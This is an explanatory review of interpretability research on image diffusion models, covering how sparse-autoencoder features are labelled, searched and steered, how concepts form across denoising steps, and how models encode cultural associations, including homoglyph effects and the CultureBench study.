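In a language model, people can read the text that a feature is active on. If it is active on "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Bordeaux", an obvious first guess is that it represents French cities. In an image network, a feature is active at positions in a grid, and a person or a program has to describe in words what appears there.

A quick way to name a feature in an SAE trained on CLIP's own vectors is to use the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's vector. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-Scope* that this doesn't work for a diffusion transformer, because its feature vectors are not aligned with text as CLIP's are.

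The usual alternative is to ask a language model or vision-language model what a feature's strongest examples have in common. Tinaz and colleagues distrust the answers because these models make mistakes about spatial relations and counts, sometimes mention objects that are not there, and change their answers when the request is reworded. The method is also too expensive to run on many images, so a label may be based on only a few dozen.

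Their own method uses no language model. They generated images from 40,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran programs that detect, name and outline the objects in each image. A feature gets an object's name if the region where it is active and the region inside the object's outline have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area that the two regions share divided by the total area that they cover. For example, if a feature is active at 45 positions, a dog covers 45 positions and 30 of these are the same, the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5, so the feature doesn't get the label "dog".

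This makes labels easier to produce and more consistent, but it can only name objects. A feature for soft light or a crowded layout would get no label, or the label of some object that tends to appear with it. When Tinaz and colleagues needed features for cartoons and paintings, they relied partly on looking at the example pictures.

One response is to use features without naming them, which RIEBench showed can be useful. Another is to choose a label first and then look for a feature that matches it. Xu and colleagues had people mark which of a set of generated images contained nudity, then selected the single feature that best followed those marks. On 118 new images from different scenes, the feature's strength separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a random image with nudity scored higher than a random image without it 98% of the time. The feature works as a detector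 of nudity, but it could still represent large areas of bare skin, since a feature for that would score almost as well.

### Several labels fit the same images

Suppose the 64 strongest examples of a feature all show red dresses at parties. The feature could represent red, dresses, fabric or formal wear, because every example contains all four. Looking at more red dresses won't settle the question. It takes images on which the four labels make different predictions:

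| Test image | If it means red | If it means dress | If it means fabric | If it means formal wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Blue summer dress | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Beige curtain | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Black dinner jacket | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active |

Suppose the feature has a strength of 5 on the red party dresses, 2 on the car, 3 on the summer dress, and 0 on the curtain and the jacket. The zeros rule out fabric and formal wear, but neither of the other labels is right by itself. The feature seems to add 2 for red and 3 for a dress. Its strongest examples are therefore all red dresses, and anyone who saw only those would expect it to be inactive on a red car.

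Measuring how similar the examples are, as Surkov and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because a set of red party dresses would get a high score whichever of the four labels was correct.

Researchers can use image models to generate the comparisons they are missing. If they have no photograph of a blue dress at a party, they can prompt for one. This works less well for combinations that the model rarely produces, such as the unusual colours that Flux often failed to produce for Mazur and colleagues. Where two properties almost always occur together in the training data, training may also have done little to make the model learn separate features for them, in which case "red dress" might be the most accurate label available.

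A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but misdescribe what the feature does, as seems to be the case for the negation feature in Flux. A label therefore needs evidence from both steering and the images that activate the feature.

### Searching for a feature by description

D-Scope connects those two kinds of evidence. A user types a phrase such as "red dress", and D-Scope searches for the feature whose examples fit it best, instead of writing a label for every feature.

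To prepare the search, Xu and colleagues generate 10,000 images and find where a given feature is strongest in each one. They cut out a small patch around each of these positions and keep the 64 patches where the feature is strongest. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, turns each patch into a vector. The search represents the feature by the average of these vectors, with more weight on patches where the feature is stronger.

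The phrase "red dress" names an object as well as a colour, so a plain search may return a feature for dresses. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress". In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first for redness and the second for dresses. The vector for "red dress" is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "dress" is (0, 1). The dictionary contains a feature for dresses at (0, 1) and one for red things at (1, 0).

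The plain search takes inner products with (0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.8 for the dress feature and 0.6 for the red one, so it wrongly returns the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" leaves (0.6, −0.2). The inner products are now −0.2 for the dress feature and 0.6 for the red one, so the search returns the red feature.

To test the features, Xu and colleagues added each one to the image network while it generated a picture, but only in the area of the object they wanted to change. They used 100 target changes, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one or straight hair into curly hair, with ten prompts for each. They used SigLIP 2 to measure how much closer the edited area came to the phrase. For comparison, they built a reference direction by generating an image from the full target prompt and subtracting the average activation of the original object from that of the changed one.

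| Model | Average gain, plain search | Average gain, with subtraction | Best dictionary's share of the reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 0.0218 | 0.0306 | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 0.0179 | 0.0199 | 78% |
| SANA | 0.0198 | 0.0284 | 86% |

The averages cover 15 dictionaries for each model, and the last column uses the search with subtraction. That search reached on average 79%, 69% and 82% of the reference gain. These percentages are high for a single feature, especially since the reference method uses a picture of the desired result.

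They are also best-case numbers, because Xu and colleagues tried ten steering strengths for each picture and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score. The reference method got the same advantage, but a user who has to choose a strength in advance would do worse with either method. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to compute the final score, so a feature that suits SigLIP 2's quirks would do well at every stage. The benchmark results include no randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the gain comes from keeping the best of ten attempts. Both searches got ten attempts, so the difference between their results suggests that the choice of feature matters, but that comparison also relies on SigLIP 2 scores.

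Xu and colleagues used a more independent check in an experiment on artistic styles. They chose the feature whose activations were most specific to a style, reversed it during generation, and used a separately trained classifier to check whether the style was gone. In the best configuration for SANA-Sprint, this removed the target style in 53.8% of images, compared with 3.5% when they reversed another style's feature. For Nitro-1-PixArt, the figures were 44.0% and 1.2%. This is good evidence that the features are specific to their styles, although many images kept the style, and the classifiers already recognised the ten tested styles well.

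These results don't fully settle the red dress example, because the benchmark adds a feature found with "red dress" only to dresses. If the dress turns red, the feature may represent red in general or only the red of clothing, and one would have to add it to a car to find out. Adding a feature can also change the rest of the picture. With the best dictionary for SANA-Sprint, the single feature did so slightly more than the reference direction (0.166 against 0.147 on LPIPS), even though it had a smaller effect on the target.

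### Generating the image that activates a feature most

A feature may represent something that its examples don't make obvious. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) generate a picture specifically to activate one feature as strongly as possible. Researchers had long used this technique, feature visualization, on image recognition networks. Applying it to a diffusion model takes some extra steps:

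1. Find the denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the 20 strongest, and pick one of them.
2. Steer the model with the feature to get a starting picture, and encode this as an image latent.
3. Add the amount of noise that the network expects at the chosen step (optional, because it helped for some features and not for others).
4. Compute how each number in the latent affects the feature's strength, and change the latent slightly to increase it.
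5. Repeat the last two steps 100 times and decode the result.

Without a starting picture, the result was always noise. Even with one, the calculation tends to produce patterns that activate the feature strongly but that people can't recognise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski discourage this by shifting and rotating the latent slightly before each pass, which favours patterns that still activate the feature after small movements, and by penalising latent values outside the range the decoder normally receives.

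Szokalski and Modrzejewski used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, with an existing SAE for one layer in the upsampling half of the U-Net. The example images for feature 9984 had no object or texture in common, and steering produced a fairly uniform pattern of grey-beige strokes. The optimised pictures consistently showed colourful strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, across different starting seeds and denoising steps. The example images turned out to be arranged along the same diagonal, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the feature responds to diagonal composition.

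This is plausible, and a language model asked to summarise the examples could easily have missed it. But the example images are weaker evidence than they seem, because people find diagonals more easily once they know to look for them. A better test would be to mirror the images, which reverses the diagonals but keeps the objects the same. If the label is right, the feature should then activate much more weakly.

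The optimised pictures are also far from what the network normally processes. Feature 9984 reached a strength of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in ordinary use. Two individual neurons reached 14.3 and 11.7, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski take such excessive values in neurons as a sign that the optimisation has found unnatural patterns. High strength alone therefore can't show that a picture reveals the feature's meaning.

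The settings also influence the picture. Feature 14 first produced a muddy texture that looked like a crowd, and stronger random shifts turned it into cables. The researchers preferred the cables partly because they matched the example images, so the match isn't independent evidence of what the feature means. The seed can also mislead. When the researchers steered one neuron, a house-like shape appeared, but it also appeared for unrelated neurons with the same seed, so it came from the starting noise.

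The study covers one model and one layer, and people judged all the results by eye. Szokalski and Modrzejewski say it covers the first 30 neurons and the first 30 SAE features, which they used to tune the method. The features in their main examples have much higher numbers, such as 9984 and 10331, so these look like selected cases. These cases show that optimised pictures can suggest a label that examples and steering miss, but not how often this happens.

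### A different dictionary can give different features

The list of features depends on choices made in building the SAE, which is a separate network trained on top of the image model. The image model may therefore represent dresses even if the SAE has no feature for them.

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs to study such choices. They used two image models, five layers, three ways of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the activations or setting the SAE's starting values. Every dictionary had 18,432 features. They measured how many features had been active recently in training, and checked a sample of 184 features for enough example images to interpret. Here are five of the SAEs, all of which keep the 64 strongest features at each position:

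| Image model and layer | Starting offset | Variance explained | Features in use | Sampled features with enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 2 | Zero | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 26 | Mean activation | 94.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | Zero | 99.56% | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | Mean activation | 99.58% | 35.0% | 18.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | Geometric median | 99.58% | 97.9% | 47.3% |

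Reconstruction quality is not enough to choose an SAE by. The SAE in the first row reconstructs its layer almost perfectly, yet it uses fewer than 300 of its features, and only one of the 184 sampled features had enough examples. In the last three rows, the image model, layer and reconstruction quality are practically the same. These SAEs differ only in the starting value of one offset vector, which training then adjusts, yet the share of features in use ranges from 18% to 98%.

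Some features lacked enough examples because of how "enough" was defined. A feature had to be active in at least 64 of 1,000 images (6.4%), so a good feature for an object that appears in one picture in a thousand would fail. The search for "red dress" uses a more lenient threshold of 64 in 10,000 images, but it would also miss that feature. Dictionaries and the tools built on them can therefore miss rare concepts even when the image model represents them.

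Random starting weights are another source of variation. Xu and colleagues trained each SAE only once, and they cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds can learn different features. That result comes from language models, so it is a reason to test visual dictionaries but doesn't show how much their features vary between seeds. Researchers could test this directly by training an SAE twice with different seeds, matching each feature in one dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the other, and counting how many pairs point in almost the same direction and are active on the same images.

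A labelling method might produce convincing labels even for features that have no meaning, because people readily see a theme in any 64 pictures and an optimised image always shows something. To test for this, one can run the whole labelling procedure on a random baseline, such as random directions or an SAE trained on a network with random weights, and count the convincing labels. The experiments described so far include a few partial baselines. Haas and colleagues found that random directions of the same length barely changed a face, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment, features for the wrong style rarely removed the target style. These results support the claim that some features have specific effects, but they do not show that the features' labels are correct.

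Two different dictionaries can both describe a model accurately. One might have separate features for "red" and "dress", and another might have features for "red dress", "blue dress" and "red car", yet both could reconstruct the same activations. The results of using them should still agree, and the evidence for this is encouraging. On SANA-Sprint, a feature found by the search with subtraction brought the edited area closer to the phrase for all 15 dictionaries, with average gains between 0.026 and 0.033. The dictionaries also worked without retraining on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was made.

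We can be fairly confident that SANA-Sprint contains some direction that can turn a dress red, but much less confident that it has a feature for red dresses, because another dictionary might split the same content differently. Feature counts, used for example to compare how much detail a model has learned about two subjects, depend even more on the dictionary.

### Reading the layout before anything is visible

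Denoising makes a feature's meaning harder to establish than in a one-pass network, because the image network runs many times on a changing input. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To predict where each object would appear in the finished picture, they looked up the object names of the strongest features at every position and compared them with the nouns in the prompt.

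In the first step, before the model had removed any noise, the maps already overlapped with the actual objects, with an average IoU of about 0.26 at the bottleneck. The model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. This overlap is only a rough match, though, and a guess that always marked the centre of the picture would also overlap with many objects. The maps were much better by the middle of the run and improved little after that.

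The labels come from objects in the finished image, so they may not match what a feature represents at the first step. If a first-step feature is active where a dog will appear 49 steps later, the method labels it a dog feature, but it might represent foreground objects of any kind.

Tinaz and colleagues also steered the features at the bottleneck. During the early steps, they strengthened the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere, and the object appeared in that quarter. This shows that early features can influence the layout, but it is weaker evidence that the features are named correctly. In the example that illustrates the method, the prompt, "An apple in a basket", already includes the object, so the edit may only determine where it goes.

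The same kind of edit failed in the middle of the run. Strengthening "book" in the top left turned a tea cup there into a second book and left the large book that filled the scene where it was. Features for cartoons and paintings, by contrast, produced their style when added in the middle. Adding them early changed the composition without producing the style, and adding them at the end changed only fine texture.

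These edits may not have used the same concept each time. Each step has its own dictionary, so Tinaz and colleagues chose a cartoon feature from the middle step and looked for its counterpart at the other steps by comparing lists of object names. Two features can share object names but differ in style, so the early edit may have failed because the matching picked the wrong feature, or because style isn't settled that early.

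### Changing the prompt partway through

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) does not use dictionaries. Its method starts with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switches to "a realistic photo of an old person" at some step, and lets the model finish the picture. A vision-language model judges whether the person in the picture is old. Repeating this for every step and many seeds gives the chance that a concept introduced at a given step will appear in the finished picture.

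The experiments covered about 800 combinations of concept and context in Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1-dev. Style, colour, weather, season and time of day had to be introduced early in denoising. Age and gender could usually be introduced until about the middle, and accessories even later. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity could be introduced later than other demographic attributes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux generally fixed concepts earlier than the other three models.

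How late a concept could enter an image also depended on the scene. In SDXL, a cat could enter a living room later in the run than a horse could, and medical scrubs could enter later in a hospital than in a street. Unusual combinations need more of the run, perhaps because more of the existing scene has to change. So "horse" or "scrubs" isn't settled at any single step, and an average over contexts can hide large differences.

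The two studies seem to disagree about style. Sammani and colleagues found that style is among the first things to become fixed, while Tinaz and colleagues' style features worked best in the middle of generation. Differences in method may explain much of this. When Sammani and colleagues switched prompts early, the new prompt also applied during the middle steps, whereas Tinaz and colleagues edited one stage at a time. Tinaz and colleagues could also make a feature stronger than a prompt normally would, and they used an older model. The point at which a prompt can no longer add a style may not be when that style first appears in the activations.

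### Dictionaries that take time into account

Training a separate SAE for each step makes it hard to follow a concept, as the matching of cartoon features shows. *TIDE* instead uses one dictionary for all steps of PixArt-α. Before encoding an activation $x$, it adjusts for the current step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

The scale and shift depend on the step and start from values that the image model uses for this purpose. On new data, the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions rose from 0.935 to 0.944, or from 0.962 to 0.964 when the SAE trained on a random sixteenth of the positions. These gains are small, and better reconstruction doesn't show that a feature means the same thing at every step.

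A feature's meaning may change between denoising steps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski made optimised images for feature 10331 at three steps. Two clearly showed a human figure, and the third showed a plain surface. The feature also reached its highest strength at the step where it was least often among the strongest features, so how often a feature is active is a poor guide to when it matters most.

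Yeung and colleagues give each feature its own course through the whole run. They train the SAE mainly on what their linear rule fails to predict from the previous recording:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at recording $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the rule's parameters. Suppose the rule predicts that each value will be 0.9 times the previous one, and the five recordings are 0, 0, 5, 4.5 and 4.05. The remainders are then 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, because new information enters at the third recording and the last two only carry it forward. An SAE trained on the original values has to reconstruct all three nonzero recordings, while one trained on the remainders only has to reconstruct the third.

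In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of the features trained on remainders had most of their effect at a single transition between recordings, compared with 4% of those trained on the original activations. Part of that gap comes from measuring the effect with the same linear rule. Measuring it with simple differences between recordings gave 59% and 37%.

Yeung and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they switched from one prompt to another at one of four known points, using 290 pairs of prompts. They then estimated the time of the switch using only the five features that changed most and when those features normally have their effect. The estimate was right in 60% of cases with the new SAE and in 25% with the ordinary one, which is no better than guessing among the four points.

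They also trained classifiers to find the time of the switch from the features of four kinds of dictionary:

| Dictionary | Correct, using all features | Correct, using five features | Follows a feature across steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole run, trained on remainders | 45% | 40% | Yes |
| One for the whole run, trained on activations | 31% | 33% | Yes |
| Separate for each step, trained on remainders | 63% | 42% | No |
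| One shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | Yes |

Separate dictionaries do best with all features because each feature belongs to one step, so knowing which features changed is almost enough to determine the answer. But a researcher can't use them to follow a feature through the run. The new SAE makes this possible and does better than the other two designs that also allow it. But it reconstructs the activations less accurately, explaining 47% of their variance, compared with 58% for the ordinary SAE trained on whole runs.

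These results come from one layer and one trained SAE of each kind, and they concern only when a feature matters. Yeung and colleagues found that the five features that helped determine when a change occurred did not identify what kind of change it was. They leave open what the features mean and what causal role they play.

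## Cultural associations inside image models

A cultural association is a model's tendency to link a place, a people or a language with particular visual content, such as a kind of roof, a style of dress or a skin colour. A country's name, the language of the prompt or even a single letter can trigger it. A label such as "Korean" is even harder to check than "red dress", because people disagree about what counts as Korean.

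### Associations, defaults, knowledge and stereotypes

A cultural association is easy to confuse with a default, cultural knowledge or a stereotype. A default is what appears when the prompt names no culture. Cultural knowledge is the ability to draw a culture's buildings, clothes or customs correctly when the prompt asks for them. A stereotype is a narrow, often unflattering picture of a group that the model applies to far more of the group's members than it fits.

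The table below uses invented numbers for an invented country, Ruvia, where people marry either in white dresses or in red robes with a knotted sash. Each column covers 100 images, and one image can count in several rows.

| What the image shows | Prompt: "a wedding" | Prompt: "a wedding in Ruvia" | Photographs of real Ruvian weddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dress | 94 | 4 | 60 |
| Red robe | 2 | 96 | 40 |
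| Red robe with a correctly tied sash | 0 | 90 | 40 |
| Village setting | 10 | 88 | 15 |

The model shows a white wedding dress by default. Naming Ruvia in the prompt raises the number of red robes from 2 to 96, which shows that the model associates Ruvia with them. Judging the model's knowledge requires someone familiar with Ruvian clothes to check the details, and the sash is right in 90 of the 96 robes. The stereotype is visible only when the images are compared with photographs of real Ruvian weddings. Most real couples marry in white and few marry in a village, but the model puts nearly all of them in red robes and 88 of them in a village.

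Each of these can change without the others. If the model drew every sash tied wrongly, the association would be just as strong but the knowledge would be poor. If it drew 40 red robes and 60 white dresses, as in the photographs, that part of the stereotype would disappear, but the association would remain, because 40 is still far more than 2. The images for "a wedding" are almost no evidence of how well the model can draw a Ruvian one.

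An image model can't avoid having cultural defaults, because a picture of a wedding has to show some kind of wedding. *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models* (Cetinic, 2022) compares Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, a closed model from OpenAI. For the prompt "Songs of faith and devotion", Stable Diffusion produced mostly Christian imagery, while DALL-E 2 produced mostly what Cetinic calls "eastern-centric" images. Cetinic suspects that OpenAI tried to correct a Western bias and merely reversed it.

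The two models also differed on "Starry night". Stable Diffusion produced something like Van Gogh's painting and DALL-E 2 did not. OpenAI had removed pictures that occurred many times in its training data, to stop the model from copying them, and Cetinic argues that the model therefore also lost associations that depend on a famous picture. The comparison used only a few images per prompt, and OpenAI has not published the training data, so these explanations are plausible guesses. Whether or not they are right, whoever decides what to filter out is also making a cultural choice.

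### Why a culture is harder to isolate than an object

A program can outline a dog in a picture and check whether a feature is active inside the outline. A culture has no single area to outline because it can affect clothes, buildings, faces, food, plants and the colour of the light, in different parts of the image and perhaps at different denoising steps. Sammani and colleagues found that the time of day had to enter early in the run, while accessories could enter late. A direction computed at one layer and one step might therefore capture the evening light but miss the jewellery.

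Comparing prompts doesn't separate these parts either, because the difference between "a wedding in Ruvia" and "a wedding" includes the robe, the village and the faces. Entanglement is usually easy to recognise for an object, since a direction for glasses, for example, shouldn't make anyone older. But researchers have to decide what belongs to a culture before they can say what is entangled with it. One researcher might want a Ruvian direction to leave skin colour alone, because anyone can be Ruvian, while another might consider the direction incomplete if it never changes the faces.

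Researchers also have to choose where to draw the boundaries between cultures. Spanish speakers could count as one culture or twenty, and India as one or several. The average of a group that is too broad may describe nobody in it, while a very narrow group may have too few images to find a feature, especially since dictionary-learning methods already tend to miss rare concepts.

### Region neurons in CLIP

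CLIP provided early evidence that a single neuron can respond to many signs of a place. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP's image encoder, not the text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses, and found "region neurons" in its last convolutional layer. Such a neuron might respond to a country's architecture, clothing, wildlife and script, to the faces of its most common ethnic group, and to pictures of its cities' written names. Many of these neurons also responded to their region on an unlabeled world map.

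About 4% of the neurons were regional by a fairly conservative definition, and up to 8% were by a looser one. Only about 4% of the regional neurons were for Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's population. The version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues studied most closely had neurons for three parts of Africa, while some Western countries had their own neuron or even several for different parts of the country.

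Counting neurons is a poor way to measure knowledge because a network can represent a place through a combination of neurons rather than a single one. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but that its researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They think the information may exist as a direction or in some more complicated form.

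The researchers examined one neuron, which they labelled "East Africa", by sorting more than 400 images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, mostly related to people's ethnicity, a pattern that the top examples alone would not have revealed. The label is also doubtful, because the country name that activated the neuron most was "Ghana", which is in West Africa.

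Some neurons linked a region with a subject in ways that reflect an American viewpoint or prejudice. A neuron for immigration responded to Latin America, and one for terrorism responded to the Middle East. These responses are evidence about which inputs activate a neuron, but they don't show what a text-to-image model would draw.

CLIP's image encoder recognised Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing and activated its neurons for the matching regions, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with the word's meaning.

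### One letter from another script

Changing a single letter in a prompt can change which culture a text-to-image model depicts. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced letters in English prompts with homoglyphs, characters from other scripts that look almost the same. For example, the Latin "A" and the Greek "Α" look alike but have different character codes. When the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" was Greek, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the pictures looked like Athens. Replacing the "o" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic character changed the faces, clothes and jewellery.

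For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they measured the effect with thirty short prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and religion. They generated ten images per prompt with the foreign character and ten without it, from the same seeds. OpenCLIP then scored how well each image matched a version of the prompt that named the culture:

$$\text{Relative Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde x_i, z_i) - S(x_i, z_i)}{S(x_i, z_i)}$$

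Here $x_i$ is the image without the character, $\tilde x_i$ the image with it, $z_i$ the prompt that names the culture, and $S$ the similarity between image and prompt. If a Greek letter raises the similarity to "A small Greek town" from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25%. The Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings, the Korean and African characters strongly affected images of people, and the Arabic one affected images of all three subjects. The score can't separate accurate content from stereotypes, because either can bring an image closer to the word "Greek".

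Sometimes the images changed in ways that nobody could link to a culture, such as a different colour scheme or setting. Scripts and cultures also correspond only loosely. For example, the letter "ọ" occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages, and it made DALL-E 2's images look Vietnamese but Stable Diffusion's look African.

Struppek and colleagues give good causal evidence that the effect comes from the text encoder. They subtracted the text embedding of a Latin letter from that of a Korean one and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt, which gave the images a Korean look. They also fine-tuned only the encoder to treat five foreign characters like a Latin "o". This removed almost all of the effect and hardly changed image quality (FID was 17.05 before and 17.22 after).

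This shows that the encoder passes on the cultural signal. As with Van Gogh's style, the image network may still store what the temple or the necklace looks like.

Struppek and colleagues also tested statistically whether an encoder places the characters of a script closer to words for the matching culture than to words for Western culture. In the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the effect sizes for five scripts ranged from 1.07 to 1.86, and all were significant. In a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages, they ranged from −0.46 to 0.40, and none was significant. Multilingual training may therefore weaken the link between a script and a culture. The test measured only the encoders' vectors, not generated images.

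Whether weakening the link is an improvement depends on what users want. Struppek and colleagues mostly treat the link as a bias that others could exploit, but they also suggest that people could use letters from their own script to avoid the Western default.

### CultureBench and the search for culture features

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Culture Fades* that a Turkish prompt for "a traditional building" should produce a building with Turkish characteristics, but current models often produce one that is culturally neutral or fits an English-speaking country. They call the desired behaviour cultural consistency.

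To measure it, they built CultureBench, a collection of 7,932 images from 15 groups defined by language and region. The languages are Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian, and the French group covers parts of Africa. Each image has two captions, one naming a cultural style and an object, such as "an Italian building", and the other naming only the object. They translated both captions into the local language, so the language is the only clue to the culture in the second caption.

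The CultureVQA score comes from an output audit in which two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify each generated image as one of the 15 groups or "unrecognisable". The score is the percentage of images that they assign to the right group. Random choice among the 16 answers would give about 6%.

Shi and colleagues then looked inside two diffusion models designed for prompts in many languages, PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion:

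1. In each layer of the text encoder, they measured the attention between the cultural word and the object word, and subtracted the same measure for the prompt without the cultural word. The difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the attention values from the peak layer.
3. For each culture, they gave every feature a score, $f \times \mu$, where $f$ is the share of samples in which the feature is active and $\mu$ is its average strength when active. A feature that is active in 60% of the Korean samples with an average strength of 5 scores 3. One that is active in 90% with a strength of 1 scores only 0.9.
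4. They kept the few features whose scores stood out and dropped those that were also strong without the cultural word.

The "culture-sensitive neurons" described in the paper are features of an autoencoder, not neurons of the text encoder. The highest-scoring features differed across the six cultures shown.

The researchers tested the features by masking them on prompts with the cultural word and amplifying them on prompts without it. Amplification multiplies a feature's strength by $1+\lambda$. The paper gives $\lambda$ as 6 in one place and 7 in another, so the features became seven or eight times as strong. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the features alone and trained a small added module at the same layer on images from CultureBench.

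| Prompt | Change to the model | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cultural word | None | 35.62 | 44.54 |
| With cultural word | Chosen features masked | 7.65 | 12.04 |
| With cultural word | Random features masked | 33.04 | 42.45 |
| Object only | None | 21.65 | 23.05 |
| Object only | Chosen features amplified | 33.91 | 30.06 |
| Object only | Random features amplified | 21.04 | 20.38 |
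| Object only | Module trained at the same layer | 36.63 | 32.66 |

In both models, the chosen features had a large effect and random ones had almost none. Amplifying the chosen features in PEA-Diffusion also made images match the prompt better and score higher for general visual appeal.

### Is the knowledge present but weakly activated?

Shi and colleagues hypothesize that the models have cultural knowledge but don't activate it strongly enough, and several results support this. Adding the cultural word raises the score by 14 points in PEA-Diffusion and 21 in AltDiffusion, so both models can draw more cultural content than they do without it. Amplification also supports the hypothesis. Multiplying a feature by seven has no effect if its value is zero, so if amplification changes the images, the features must already have been slightly active without the cultural word.

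A further demonstration used a neutral English prompt and the same seed each time, with the features for China, Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine activated. The resulting images had five different styles. These are only examples, but they avoid a problem with the main test, where the language of the prompt changes along with the culture.

The hypothesis fits PEA-Diffusion better than AltDiffusion. Amplification closed 88% of the gap between prompts with and without the cultural word in PEA-Diffusion, but only about a third of it in AltDiffusion. The trained module closed the whole gap in PEA-Diffusion, but this doesn't support the hypothesis, because the training images could have taught the model something new.

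Weak activation also can't explain the failures that remain when the prompt names the culture. Even then, the evaluators assigned more than half of AltDiffusion's images and nearly two thirds of PEA-Diffusion's to the wrong group or to none. Some of the knowledge may be missing. Many objects may also look much the same everywhere. CultureBench includes prompts such as "Silver milk jug", and a good picture of a Polish milk jug may have no visibly Polish features. Both cases count as failures in the score.

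The search may also have found something that isn't specific to culture. A prompt without the cultural word has no attention between that word and the object, so the peak in the first step may belong to a layer that links any adjective to its noun. Repeating the search with "wooden" or "large" would show whether those words produce the same peak.

The random features are also a weak control. In a sparse autoencoder, most features are zero on any given input, so masking a random selection changes little, whatever the features represent. The chosen features, by definition, activate often and strongly. A fairer control would have been to mask equally active features unrelated to culture, or to mask the Korean features on Italian prompts.

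Masking also did more than cancel the cultural word. The CultureVQA score fell to 7.65, far below the 21.65 that PEA-Diffusion reached with the object alone. The features may also carry the cultural signal from the prompt's language, which would support the hypothesis. But masking could also have damaged the images enough to make them unrecognisable. The masking results include only the CultureVQA score, so they don't show which explanation is right.

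If the program selects the Korean set of features to amplify for a prompt written in Korean, it gives the model much the same information as the word "Korean" would. The experiment would then show that the text encoder contains a usable control for Korean content, but not that the model can activate that control from the prompt's language alone.

With 100 captions from outside CultureBench, amplification raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15 to 22 and AltDiffusion's from 15 to 20. If each caption produced one image, these are gains of seven and five images, which could easily be chance. With the trained module, the scores reached 35 and 32, and gains of that size are less likely to be chance. Shi and colleagues say they don't claim to have established what individual features cause.

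On this evidence, both models can produce some cultural content that they usually leave out. Weak activation seems to explain a different share of the gap in each model. This conclusion may not apply to other models with low scores. SDXL scored 9.36 on the prompts without a cultural word, but its images also matched the text less well than those of any other model tested, so it may have failed to interpret many of the prompts correctly.

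### A recognisable image can be a stereotype

CultureVQA gives higher scores to images that a vision-language model can assign to a culture, which can favour stereotypes. In the Ruvian wedding example, if the evaluator recognises every image with a red robe as Ruvian, and no others, the stereotyped model would score 96 and a model that matched the photographs would score 40. A system tuned to this score would learn to avoid showing Ruvian couples in white.

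Shi and colleagues are aware of the risk. Their definition requires a cultural element to suit the context and be roughly consistent with real-world statistics, which would rule out a village in 88% of Ruvian weddings. A team of experts from several cultures reviewed the collected images and prioritized removing stereotypes. Experts also checked the categories and a sample of the annotations, and filtered the cultural descriptions, which a language model had written.

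These safeguards improve the reference images and captions, but they don't apply to the images the models generate, and CultureVQA doesn't penalize stereotypes in those images. As $\lambda$ increased, the images moved closer to what the researchers call the prototypical features of the target culture, and the score rose until $\lambda$ reached 7. The score could have risen because the images became more accurate or because they became more stereotyped.

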